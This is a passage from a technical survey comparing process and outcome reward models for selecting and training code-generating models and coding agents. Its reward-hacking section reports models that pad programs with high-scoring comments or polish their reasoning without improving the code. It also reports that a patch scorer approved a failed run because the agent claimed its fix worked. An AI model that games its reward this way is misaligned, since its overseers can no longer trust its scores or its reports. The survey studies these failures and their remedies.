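The Qwen team examined the same kind of case but took the opposite view of success, that a good PRM should reject a solution with a faulty step even if the final answer is right. On average, Skywork-PRM-7B found the mistake in 27.8% of these cases, the PRM trained on human labels in 38.2%, and the team's own 72-billion-parameter PRM in 58.1%. A PRM that improves on this measure will tend to get worse on that of Lee and colleagues. Some of these cases are not true recoveries, since some mistakes are harmless or cancel out.

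Lee and colleagues' measure is the relevant one for choosing among programs, because only the finished program has to work. How often recoveries occur depends on what the PRM scores. In finished code, a faulty function usually stays faulty, because later functions call it and do not rewrite it. But in the reasoning before the code, a model may propose a greedy algorithm, find a counterexample and switch to dynamic programming. A PRM that stops at the first bad sentence would reject the correct program that follows. Scoring only the final code, or using only the last score, avoids this.

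#### Correct parts in a wrong whole

A program can also fail when every part looks right. Suppose a helper function correctly returns the distinct values of a list "from largest to smallest". The main function then returns the next-to-last element, which would be right if the order were from smallest to largest. On the public example, 4, 1, 9, the program returns 4, which is correct. On 5, 5, 3, it returns 5 instead of 3. A scorer that judges each function by its own description would give both high scores. A scorer that reads the whole prefix at each step could detect the conflict, but so could an ORM.

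In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured a related failure in mathematics. They split 354 problems into intermediate questions and tested six models. On 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, it answered each intermediate question separately at least once in eight attempts but never solved the full problem, even when given the steps and their answers. Removing likely grading errors reduced this to 24–37%. These shares would be lower on ordinary problems, because Wang and colleagues selected cases where a model could solve the parts but not the whole.

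Their small test on code suggests the opposite. On ten LiveCodeBench problems, 6.5% of attempts passed without help, 41.2% with an outline of the steps, and 88.8% with the outline and verified helper functions. When the model had correct parts, it usually combined them properly. Ten problems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result somewhat supports checking programs function by function, provided the checks are as reliable as tests.

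### What step labels add in theory

Step labels show where a solution went wrong. If a failed 20-step solution has only a final label, the first mistake could be at any of the 20 steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses training a verifier to judge whether a chain of n steps reaches the right answer. In this analysis, if no step is redundant, step labels reduce the number of training examples needed by a factor of about n/log n, which is 6.7 for 20 steps. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives upper limits on the number of examples needed when each faulty solution is labelled with the location of its first mistake.

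This saving may be smaller than the added work of labeling steps. For a seven-line program, n/log n is about 3.6, while Monte Carlo labels take about 50 times as many test runs as an outcome label. The theorem also assumes correct step labels, which Monte Carlo sampling does not provide.

#### The case for outcome labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome labels can be nearly as informative. They study reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, where the total reward is the sum of rewards for individual steps. The learner sees only the totals and looks for step rewards that add up to them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted average reward of a new policy is at most a constant times

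H^(3/2) · √(C log(|R|/δ)/n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts and |R| the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures coverage: the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the old one reach any given situation and take any given action. The guarantee requires that the true reward function be among those considered and that C be finite.

The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same situation. If a learned reward function gave too much reward before that point in some attempts and too little after it in others, the errors would not cancel in every combination of beginnings and endings, so they would show up in the totals. Learning from outcome labels therefore requires no more data than learning from step labels, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

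Those factors can be large, since keeping the same error limit when H rises from 5 to 40 takes up to 512 times as many attempts. The guarantee is also weaker for text. If a situation includes everything written so far, two programs with different first lines never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that covering individual situations amounts to covering whole texts when each token is an action.

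This may not be a serious obstacle for best-of-N. Selecting among N samples makes any program at most N times as likely as it was in the model's original output, so C is at most N if the ORM was trained on the same model's programs for similar problems. Coverage is a bigger concern when a different model generates the candidates, or when training changes the model that generates them.

Outcome feedback can be far worse than step feedback when a learner has to explore. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step problem with d parameters. The number of attempts needed to learn it grows exponentially with d when the learner receives only the total reward, but only as d² when it receives a reward for each step. An ORM trained on a fixed collection of programs does not have to explore, so the result is more relevant to training a code model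 than to selecting programs.

An ORM can also learn to check steps without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes its reasoning, a verdict on each step and a final verdict on the whole solution. The reward depends only on the final verdict, but the step verdicts improve too. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM agreed with human step labels more often than with its own training labels.

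### Match with the training data

Step labels should help when training data is scarce, because they provide more information per solution. Lee and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a separate scorer for each MMLU-Pro subject instead of one for all 14. Both discriminative scorers got much worse, the ORM slightly more than the PRM. The generative scorers got only a little worse and sometimes improved, probably because they could draw on knowledge already in the base model.

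The benefit of human step labels can also extend to harder problems. The Qwen team trained a PRM on human labels for MATH problems only, yet it was better at finding mistakes in olympiad problems than the PRMs trained on more varied machine-labeled data.

Chen and colleagues found that a PRM trained on mathematics usually chose programs better than one trained on code, though differences in label quality may explain this. They also report that PRMs tend to prefer solutions with similar underlying patterns, which could lead them to rank unusual but correct programs too low. In an experiment on mathematics, they trained PRMs on 400,000 examples from each of three datasets. The best results came from the dataset that combined two sources and kept only steps on which several models agreed. For a developer with a fixed budget, this suggests improving the variety and quality of the labels before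 adding more.

### Difficulty

A good selector can help more on hard problems, but step scores are also less reliable there. From GSM8K to OlympiadBench, the false-alarm rate of the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels rose almost sevenfold, compared with less than threefold for the one trained on human labels. Much of the lost reliability therefore comes from the Monte Carlo labels, since completions often fail on hard problems even from good prefixes.

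Right answers with faulty steps are also more common on hard problems, making up about 2% of ProcessBench solutions from GSM8K and 26% of those from Omni-MATH. The Qwen team argues that this makes best-of-N a misleading test of whether a PRM can check reasoning. A PRM that misses mistakes would score higher than one that finds them all, because it would accept many solutions with correct answers that the stricter PRM would reject. This happened with the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels.

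The team also thinks developers' reliance on best-of-N results is why many PRMs give low scores to final steps. In four public PRMs, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. This is not a fault for a developer who only wants working programs, but it weakens the case for paying for step labels. Even the team's best PRM, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 69.3% in best-of-8, compared with 68.9% for an ORM of the same size from the same family. The ORM was ahead on four of the seven benchmarks.

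Any scorer that reads code without running it may be unable to judge some difficult cases. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) points out that such a model cannot see an edge case that fails a hidden test. On mathematical steps, 100 labels were enough to reduce the calibration error of the paper's judge from 0.073 to 0.011. Calibration can correct scores that are too high or too low overall, but it can't reveal a bug the model missed.

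### Compute

Scoring steps need not take longer than scoring whole solutions. Lee and colleagues report these times per solution on MMLU-Pro:

| Scorer | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 0.0005 |
| Discriminative PRM | 0.0005 |
| Generative ORM | 0.0571 |
| Generative PRM | 0.0306 |

The generative PRM is faster than the generative ORM because it stops at the first step it marks as wrong, but it therefore misses any later recovery. Lee and colleagues recommend the discriminative PRM for short solutions with clean labels and tight time limits, and the generative ORM for long solutions or varied subjects if there is enough compute.

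For code, the generative ORM must also be compared with running tests. At 0.0571 seconds each, checking 128 programs would take about seven seconds, while Orlanski and colleagues needed roughly two seconds for ten tests and a small ORM. The comparison is rough because the hardware and text lengths differ, but it gives no reason to replace fast tests with written checks.

A larger PRM is not always worth the extra compute either. Chen and colleagues compared seven sizes on mathematics, from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, and found that accuracy rose quickly at first and then more slowly as size increased. Reliability estimates can also save tokens. BetaPRM used them to stop when one solution was clearly ahead and otherwise to rewrite uncertain parts. It used up to 33.57% fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-16 and was more accurate.

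## Scoring programs before they are finished

Search and reinforcement learning need scores for unfinished programs, whereas best-of-N ranks only complete ones. Search writes several beginnings, drops the weak ones and uses the remaining computation to continue the rest. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's attempts, and a failed program may contain mostly good lines that deserve credit. An ORM's score for a partial program can be unreliable because its training labels describe finished programs. A PRM learns from prefixes, so it should have its clearest advantage in these two uses.

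### Dropping weak beginnings

Suppose the programs sampled for a problem are 20 lines long, and a quarter of them take a sound approach in the first 10 lines. Half of those turn out to be correct and none of the others do, so a sampled program has a 12.5% chance of being correct.

Generating the first halves of sixteen 20-line programs takes 160 lines, the same as generating eight complete programs. Finishing four of those halves adds 40 lines, so the fair comparison is with ten complete programs.

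| Plan | Lines written | Chance of at least one correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Eight complete programs | 160 | 66% |
| Ten complete programs | 200 | 74% |
| Sixteen halves, four finished at random | 200 | 41% |
| Sixteen halves, four finished on a perfect scorer's advice | 200 | 87% |

Pruning beats sampling ten complete programs only if more than about 57% of the surviving halves are sound, compared with 25% of all halves. In an early version of *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a line-level PRM that correctly classified 84% of good prefixes and 65% of bad ones. Given four sound halves and twelve unsound ones, a PRM this accurate would accept about 3.4 sound halves and 4.2 unsound ones, so only 44% of the accepted halves would be sound. Finishing four of those gives a 63% chance of a correct program, slightly lower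 than the chance with eight complete programs, which take fewer lines. A larger PRM, or one that ranked the halves instead of accepting or rejecting them, might do better.

A wrong rejection does more harm in search than in best-of-N. If a PRM gives one line of a finished program too low a score, the program still exists, and a test or a later step score can still lead to its selection. In search, a rejected prefix is never completed. Suppose only one of the sixteen halves is sound, and it is the first half of program B for the second-largest value. It sets up two running values and starts a loop, as the faulty program F does, except that F starts both values at 0. A PRM that has learned to score this opening low might rank B's half fifth. If search keeps only the top four, all four finished programs are wrong and the oracle ceiling is zero, so no test or ORM can recover the answer. Repeated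 pruning increases the risk. If a good prefix has an 84% chance of surviving each check, independently, it survives five checks only 42% of the time.

### ORPS: searching over complete attempts

One way to avoid judging half-programs is to make every step of the search a complete program. *Reasoning Through Execution*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, does this with a method called outcome-refining process supervision (ORPS). It uses one language model and no trained reward model. Each round has four steps:

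1. For each attempt still in the search, the model writes up to 20 successors. Each has new reasoning and a complete program, which may fix a bug or switch to another strategy, such as from brute force to dynamic programming.
2. The system runs each program on unit tests. It combines the results with measures of speed and complexity into an outcome score, ω.
3. The same model reads the reasoning, the code and the test results, writes a critique, and gives a process score, ρ.
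4. The search ranks the attempts by 0.5ρ + 0.5ω and keeps the best three.

The search runs for up to five rounds. By default the model writes its own tests, so a wrong test can misdirect the search, as it can with CodeT. The main results are for LBPP, a set of 162 competition-style problems. The best-of-N baseline also selects programs by their test results.

| Model | One attempt | Best-of-N | ORPS |
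|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | 46.9% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 32.7% | 49.4% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.1% | 53.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53.7% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

ORPS clearly beat best-of-N with two of the five models. On the easier MBPP problems, best-of-N did better with all five. ORPS gained much more when it used the benchmark's own tests, which raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 77.8% on LBPP. But those tests apparently also grade the final program, so that result is little evidence of how well ORPS selects programs without them.

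Most of the method's success comes from running the code. Removing the test results lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 59.9% to 43.8%, while removing the written reasoning lowered it to 55.6%.

#### Lines against outcomes, trained against untrained

The paper also varied the timing and source of the feedback on LBPP, again with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Feedback came either after each line of reasoning or after a complete program had run, and from either a trained PRM or an untrained model. Untrained outcome-level feedback, which is ORPS itself, solved 59.9% of the problems. Trained outcome-level feedback solved 37.0%, and the two line-level versions solved 32.1% and 38.3%. The advantage of outcome feedback therefore came mainly from the untrained version. The other three versions all solved fewer problems than the model did in a single attempt (40.1%).

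Poor labels were one possible explanation, so the researchers trained two line-level PRMs, one on 13,644 labels by GPT-4o and the other on 836 steps that three of the researchers spent 12 hours each checking. The three researchers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Each PRM then replaced the critic in the search, with the same number of model calls per problem.

| Source of feedback | 20 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
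|---|---|---|---|
| PRM with GPT-4o labels | 44.4% | 37.0% | 35.8% |
| PRM with human-checked labels | 40.7% | 38.3% | 42.0% |
| ORPS | 48.4% | 55.6% | 64.2% |

The PRM with GPT-4o labels led to worse programs as the search grew, much as a flawed selector can get worse with more candidates. Differences of a few points may come from the setup, but a gap of 22 points is too large for that. By the paper's formula, the default settings of ORPS take 640 calls, yet its main result of 59.9% is lower than the 64.2% in this table for 100 calls.

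These results are evidence against trained line-level PRMs, at least those trained on a few thousand labels, but not against intermediate feedback. ORPS depends on such feedback, using scores after every round to decide which attempts continue. Its advantage is that its critic can use test results, because a complete draft can be run and a line of reasoning can't. When the researchers removed the test results, ORPS did about as well as the trained PRMs. A fairer test of training would give a trained PRM the same test results at the same points, as CodePRM does for finished candidates.

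### Giving credit to parts of a program

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for code, a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Every line gets the same reward. If all of a model's attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the problem. Partial credit for passing some tests is one remedy, and *Beyond Binary* (2026) studies how to turn it into a reward without a learned scorer. Program F would earn 0.5 for passing two of the four lists, but that score doesn't show that the fault is in its second line.

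#### Line rewards from a PRM

Dai and colleagues used their line-level PRM for this purpose. They trained two models of similar size on a collection that included about 30,000 coding problems with tests. The PRM added a reward at the end of every line, with a weight of 0.25 if the program failed its tests and 0.025 if it passed. They also initialized the *value function* from the PRM. This network predicts the final reward partway through an attempt, and its predictions are used in training to identify which parts did better than expected. The table gives pass@1 on 612 LiveCodeBench problems.

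| Use of the PRM | Doubao-Lite | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None, tests only | 28.2% | 27.5% |
| Line rewards | 28.9% | 28.5% |
| Starting the value function | 28.2% | 29.6% |
| Both | 29.8% | 30.1% |

The best-known result, Doubao-Lite's rise from 28.2% to 29.8%, came from combining both uses and amounts to about ten more problems solved. Line rewards alone added 0.7 points for Doubao-Lite and 1.0 for Qwen.

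The result also depended on the PRM's training data. Doubao-Lite scored highest, at 29.8%, when the data included only programs that had failed but had at least one prefix the model could complete correctly. With all the collected data it reached only 26.9%, worse than with no PRM. Two other selections gave 26.9% and 27.8%. Dai and colleagues compared these selections on LiveCodeBench itself, so 29.8% is probably somewhat optimistic.

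The PRM helped consistently on answers longer than 100 tokens, but made little difference or did slight harm on shorter ones. We would expect this if the PRM helps by locating faults, because a short program has few places where a fault could be.

#### Labels from rewritten lines

PRLCoder, the method in the final version of the paper by Ye and colleagues, labels steps without completing prefixes. It splits a known correct solution into lines or blocks and treats every prefix of that solution as good. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, then rewrites one line or block at a time and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Each rewrite either changes the segment's behavior (mutation) or tries to preserve it (refactoring). PRLCoder labels the new segment "chosen" if the altered program passes all the tests and "rejected" otherwise.

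For example, changing the starting values in program B to 0 produces program F, which fails on the list −4, −2, so the new line is labeled "rejected". Rewriting `x > first` as `first < x` doesn't change what the program does, so that line is labeled "chosen".

Each PRLCoder label takes one run of the tests, whereas Dai and colleagues may need 20 completions to check a prefix. But PRLCoder's label shows only whether the line works with the rest of this particular solution. A Monte Carlo label can mark `first = second = 0` as promising, while PRLCoder's label is closer to a reader's judgment that the line is a mistake. PRLCoder's labels also depend on good tests. In the early version, Ye and colleagues had to add tests to MBPP because faulty lines were passing.

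They trained a 6.7-billion-parameter code model and tested it on about 1,850 problems from APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS.

| Training | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 30.0% |
| StepCoder, the best outcome-only method | 36.1% |
| Line-level PRM as the reward | 35.2% |
| Preference pairs of lines | 36.7% |
| Preference pairs of blocks | 38.8% |

The last two rows use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the code model to make the chosen segment more likely than the rejected one, without a reward model. The 2.7-point gain over outcome-only training therefore comes from using step labels without a PRM. The version with a PRM scored 0.9 points below StepCoder. Its reward model classified about 75% of its training examples correctly, and Ye and colleagues suggest that line labels made it less robust.

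Even the gain from step labels is uncertain. StepCoder's score comes from its own paper, and that paper and Ye and colleagues' paper each chose test problems at random, so the problems may differ. Ye and colleagues also did not run DPO on whole-program labels, a comparison that could have separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the step labels.

#### Checklists tied to steps

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the numerical PRM with a rubric, which is a checklist for each problem. GPT-5 wrote the rubrics by comparing correct and failed solutions. The rubrics list steps that a good solution should contain, mistakes to avoid and optional insights. During training, a language model checks each item and assigns it to a step of the answer, so that only that step's tokens gain or lose credit for it.

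The case for scoring unfinished programs comes from mathematics. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. A single reward per solution, based on its final answer, mislabels all of these steps.

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 12,000 coding problems. They compared their method with using rubrics to score whole answers, and the comparison is well controlled because both methods used the same rubrics, judge and problems.

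| Training reward | LiveCodeBench | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.93% | 80.49% | 68.78% | 12.59% |
| Tests only | 40.07% | 87.80% | 77.25% | 30.69% |
| Tests and whole-answer rubrics | 40.93% | 87.80% | 75.13% | 29.52% |
| Tests and step-wise rubrics | 41.93% | 87.98% | 76.60% | 30.72% |

Assigning rubric items to individual steps improved on whole-answer rubrics by 0.18 to 1.47 points. Compared with tests alone, however, step-wise rubrics scored 1.86 points higher on LiveCodeBench, 0.65 lower on MBPP+ and almost the same on the other two benchmarks.

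#### Steps that a program can check

Some training methods need no learned judge because they reward steps that a computer can verify. In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to predict what existing programs do as they run, including the next line to execute and the values of variables. Python's interpreter supplied the right answers. They then trained the model to write code, with test results as the reward. It averaged 57.1% across coding benchmarks, compared with 53.9% for training on test results alone. A version whose first stage rewarded only predictions of a program's final output, or of an input that produces a given output, averaged 54.9%, so rewarding predictions about the intermediate steps seems to have helped. However, these are steps in running a finished program rather than in writing a new one.

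Programs that draw pictures, unlike most programs, can be usefully tested before they are finished. In *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation*, Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces an image. After each drawing command, their system adds any missing closing tags, draws the picture so far and compares it with the target. The command's reward is the change in similarity. This works because a shape, once drawn, usually stays in the picture, whereas an unfinished sorting function has no such visible progress. On a set of illustrations, the mean squared error was 5.08 after training on the final picture alone, 2.27 with the step rewards alone and 1.17 with both. The gain is far larger than any from a learned PRM for ordinary code, which suggests that the quality of the intermediate signal matters more than its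 frequency.

### Reward hacking

A model in training will exploit any flaw in its reward. This is called *reward hacking*, and learned step scores can be exploited in several ways.

The simplest way to exploit line-by-line rewards is to pad the program. If a program earns the sum of its line scores, more lines earn more reward. Dai and colleagues therefore divide each line's reward by the number of lines, but a model can still gain by adding comments, which are easier to write than correct code. Suppose eight lines of weak code score 0.2 each and eight comments score 0.9 each. Adding the comments raises the average from 0.2 to 0.55. Dai and colleagues fixed this by labeling comments 0 in the PRM's training data. If the PRM learns that label exactly, the same eight comments lower the average to 0.1. Kaduri and colleagues use a simpler protection, rewarding each command by the change in similarity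 it produces, so a command that changes nothing earns nothing. These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of a blank picture.

A second kind of hacking makes the reasoning look better without improving the program. Fan and colleagues trained a model with a reward that added a learned score for its reasoning (0 to 1) to a score for passing the tests (0 or 1). A failing program whose reasoning scored 1 therefore earned as much as a passing program whose reasoning scored 0. The reasoning score came close to its maximum within 50 training steps, while the model's performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated.

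Their remedy was to count the reasoning score only when the program passes every test. With this rule, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% across several coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained without the reasoning score. Weighting the score by the share of tests passed worked less well. But the strict rule defeats the original purpose of step rewards, which was to learn something from failed programs. Dai and colleagues instead gave their PRM ten times as much weight when a program failed. Their PRM judged lines of code rather than reasoning, which may have made it harder to exploit, though they still needed the two protections against padding.

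Rubrics have a similar problem. After a model was trained with whole-answer rubrics, 48.1% of its solutions to a set of competition mathematics problems fell into loops of repeated self-correction, apparently because the judge rewarded visible checking. Step-wise rubrics reduced this to 26.5%. Xie and colleagues also compare each step's score with the same step in other attempts, so a rubric item that every attempt satisfies adds no reward. When they removed this comparison, the model learned to put all its reasoning into one step that collected every reward, and its average accuracy in mathematics fell from 72.5% to 56.8%.

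The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using process rewards for code only to supplement test results. Experience with reward hacking supports this advice, since every successful method discussed here that used a learned step score also kept the tests.

### Why better training doesn't mean better ranking

A PRM that improves training may still be poor at choosing among finished programs, because training and selection benefit from different problems. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, a selector cannot help, but a step reward can still favor the attempt whose first mistake came latest. If all eight pass, any choice is right, but the method of Fan and colleagues can still teach the model to prefer the better reasoning. On the remaining problems, a selector must rank a correct program first without the test results that accompany the step scores in training.

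Some of the training gains don't involve scoring steps. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, starting the value function from the PRM's weights raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 2.1 points, twice as much as the line rewards did. PRLCoder's best version has no scorer that could rank anything.

Fan and colleagues compared their reward model with Skywork-Reward, a general-purpose model. In picking the sounder of two pieces of reasoning, their model was right on 62.6% of 219 pairs and Skywork-Reward on 61.6%, a difference of about two pairs. But when each supplied the reasoning score in otherwise identical training, the code model trained with theirs did better on LiveCodeBench over the first 500 steps. SWE-RM's two scorers fit the same pattern, since they were equally good selectors but very different as rewards. Testing whether a PRM from one of these training studies is a good selector would require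 having it and an ORM rank the same finished programs.

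## Selecting among patches written by coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a software project. It searches and edits files, runs commands, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Its final output is a patch, a set of changes to existing code. Several runs on the same issue each produce one patch and one trajectory, and the selector has to choose among the patches.

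Suppose program F, which wrongly returns 0 for the list −4, −2, is part of a larger project, and a user reports the bug. The project already has a test that expects 4 from the list 4, 1, 9. This is a *regression test*, which passed before the patch and should still pass afterwards. It can reveal new damage but can't show that the bug is gone. A *reproduction test*, such as one that expects −4 from the list −4, −2, fails on the old code and should pass on the repaired code. SWE-bench Verified grades patches with hidden tests that include reproduction tests, so a selector that uses reproduction tests has to write its own.

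Candidate patches also take considerable time and computing resources to generate and test. One run of the 30-billion-parameter agent trained in *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) took 22 minutes per issue on average, and every test run needs a working copy of the project with all its dependencies.

A learned selector can read the patch alone or the whole trajectory. A selector that reads a trajectory of 50 actions but returns one score for the whole run is still an outcome reward model, not a process reward model.

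### Tests and a learned score on the same patches

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared a test-based selector with a learned one on SWE-bench Verified. Their 32-billion-parameter agent solved 34.4% of the issues in one run. They then collected 26 runs per issue.

The test-based selector uses a second agent, trained to explore the project, study its existing tests and write a script of ten new ones. The selector keeps the patches that pass the most regression tests, then picks the one that passes the most generated tests. The learned selector is a 14-billion-parameter ORM that reads the issue, the trajectory and the patch, and predicts "YES" or "NO".

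| Selector | Issues solved | Share of available gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, one run | 34.4% | 0% |
| Learned score | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| Both | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect choice among 26 | 64.4% | 100% |

The shares are approximate, because the success rate of a typical run among the 26 may differ slightly from 34.4%. The performance of each selector alone levelled off quickly as the number of runs grew.

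The test-based selector levelled off because its tests seldom distinguished between candidates. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests passed even on the unrepaired code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Others failed on the official fix, mostly because the tests had bugs. On a small number of problems, up to 10% of the tests were toxic, meaning that correct patches failed them and incorrect ones passed.

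A reproduction test that passes even without the patch is easy to detect. The search method in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) runs each test with and without the patch, and gives no credit if the test passes both times. A test that rejects correct patches is harder to detect, because the selector has no official fix to run it on.

The learned selector had a different weakness. Jain and colleagues retrained it with parts of its input removed:

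| Input to the scorer | Accuracy on single runs | Best-of-26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The patch alone determines whether the tests pass, yet hiding the trajectory from the scorer lowered performance by 5.2 points. Jain and colleagues conclude that the scorer relies heavily on the agent's thoughts, the comments the agent writes between actions. In one failed run that the scorer approved, the passages it attended to most included the agent's statement that the fix worked. But hiding only the thoughts lowered performance by 1.4 points, or seven issues, so most of the trajectory's benefit seems to come from the actions and their results. An agent's test output is legitimate evidence about its patch, and much stronger evidence than the agent's confidence.

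#### Combining the two

The combined selector first keeps the n patches with the highest learned scores. It then adds each remaining patch's learned score, which lies between 0 and 1, to the number of generated tests it passes, so at this stage the learned score only breaks ties. Suppose patch P passes eight tests and has a learned score of 0.7, Q passes eight with a score of 0.4, and R passes nine with a score of 0.05. R is eliminated in the first stage, which helps if its ninth pass came from a toxic test, and P then beats Q by 8.7 to 8.4.

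Much of the improvement came from the projects' existing tests. Adding these regression tests to the learned score raised the result from 42.9% to 47.4%, and adding generated tests raised it further to 51.0%. The result was 48.8% when the generated tests came instead from an earlier system, whose model wrote them without exploring the project. Without the first-stage cutoff, the result was 49.8%.

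Adding tests also helped more than adding patches. Increasing the number of coding runs from 16 to 21 raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the testing agent instead raised it to 49.3% and usually cost much less.

### SWE-RM and the value of more training data

The learned scorer in R2E-Gym follows the design of an earlier one from SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks in which agents can run code. SWE-Gym's scorer is a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 2,636 trajectories from 11 projects. It raised the success rate of SWE-Gym's agent from 20.6% to 32.0% by choosing among 16 runs.

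SWE-RM uses the same yes-or-no format on a far larger scale. Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 trajectories from Qwen and Claude models and kept about 100,000, from about 170 projects. They removed incomplete runs, runs with broken tool calls, and issues that no run had solved, because such issues often have unfair tests. The scorer has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion at a time, and it can read up to 256,000 tokens. Training on 100,000 examples took about 20 hours on four machines with H100 chips.

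The table shows the results of choosing among 32 runs per issue on SWE-bench Verified. Agentless and DeepSWE are earlier systems.

| Selector | Basis | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one run | – | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless | Generated tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE | Generated tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym | Learned score | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | Learned score | 53.2% | 66.2% |
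| SWE-RM | Learned score | 62.0% | 74.6% |

SWE-RM's gains over a single run, 52 and 38 issues, are unusually strong for an ORM and far larger than those of any PRM on contest problems. With the stronger agent, three of the four older selectors did worse than no selection. Shum and colleagues did not test SWE-RM combined with generated tests as a selector, although that arrangement worked best in R2E-Gym.

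SWE-RM and SWE-Gym's scorer had almost the same AUC on Flash's runs, 0.783 and 0.776, although their selection results differed by 10.8 points. The AUC, again pooled across issues, is barely affected by the few inflated scores that lead to a bad best-of-32 choice.

Part of the difference comes from the size of the scorers' context windows. SWE-Gym's scorer has a 32,000-token window. When Shum and colleagues limited their own scorer to that length, it could score only 12.5% of the trajectories, and selection reached 67.4%. With 64,000 tokens it could score 88.3% of them and selection reached 70.6%, and with 256,000 it could score them all and selection reached 74.4%. A correct patch can't be selected if its trajectory is too long to score, and difficult issues tend to have the longest trajectories.

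#### Why small training sets failed

Some scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples chose worse patches as runs were added. Training sets this small covered only a few of the many routes an agent can take through a project, so a larger pool of runs was more likely to contain an unfamiliar failure that the scorers overrated. Selection improved little beyond about 25,000 training examples.

Calibration kept improving with more data. The ECE was 0.481 after training on 500 examples, about seven times its value after 100,000. The mix of examples also affected calibration more than selection. Shum and colleagues preferred a mix of two successful runs for every failed one. On Qwen3-Coder-Max's runs, a mix with four failures per success did slightly better at selection (71.8% to 71.0%), but its ECE was 0.299, compared with 0.121 for the preferred mix.

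A yes-or-no score doesn't explain the choice to a developer. *SWE-World* (2026) describes an outcome scorer that predicts the result of each unit test, writes a test report and then gives a verdict. The scorer needs the text of the tests, so it is better suited to training than to choosing a patch when nobody has written the relevant tests.

### Inspecting the agent's result directly

A scorer can avoid relying on the agent's account of its work by examining the project as the agent left it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. One model call lists the requirements from the task description without seeing the agent's answer. Other calls propose checks, run them in the final environment and review the evidence. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict for each candidate, such as "verified"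 or "refuted", and ranks the candidates by verdict.

Each task had five runs, and the choice among them mattered on the 36 tasks where some passed and others failed. The method selected a passing run on 30 of these tasks, compared with 24 when the same model scored the transcripts and 28 for the best published transcript scorer, which used a different model.

The lead is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Sun and colleagues count a task as solved if any of the top-ranked runs passed, and the coarse verdicts leave ties. If a correct run and a wrong one tie for first, the method gets full credit, but a user picking one at random would succeed only half the time. The approach still fits the evidence from R2E-Gym that what happened when the code ran is more useful than the agent's description of it.

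### What the process-based methods score

#### SWE-TRACE

Han and colleagues call the scorer in SWE-TRACE a process reward model. For each issue, a model writes a rubric that may list the files the fix should involve, the kind of edit to expect and a reasonable number of steps. The scorer rates a completed trajectory on each item and combines the ratings into a weighted sum. Training used pairs of completed trajectories and the Bradley–Terry loss. In some pairs, one trajectory passed the tests and the other failed. In others, a model judged which trajectory had followed the better process.

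The model gives one score to a finished run and was trained on comparisons of whole runs, so it is an ORM in the sense used here, though its labels contain more than pass or fail. Han and colleagues say they do not assign a reward to each step during training.

They do use it to score steps when the agent works on a new issue. The agent proposes several next actions, the scorer rates the run so far with each action added, and the agent carries out the most promising one. The scorer has to extrapolate here, because its training examples were finished runs. These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter agent on SWE-bench Verified:

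| Method | Issues solved | Minutes per issue | Executions in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| Several complete runs | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| One run with scored actions | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

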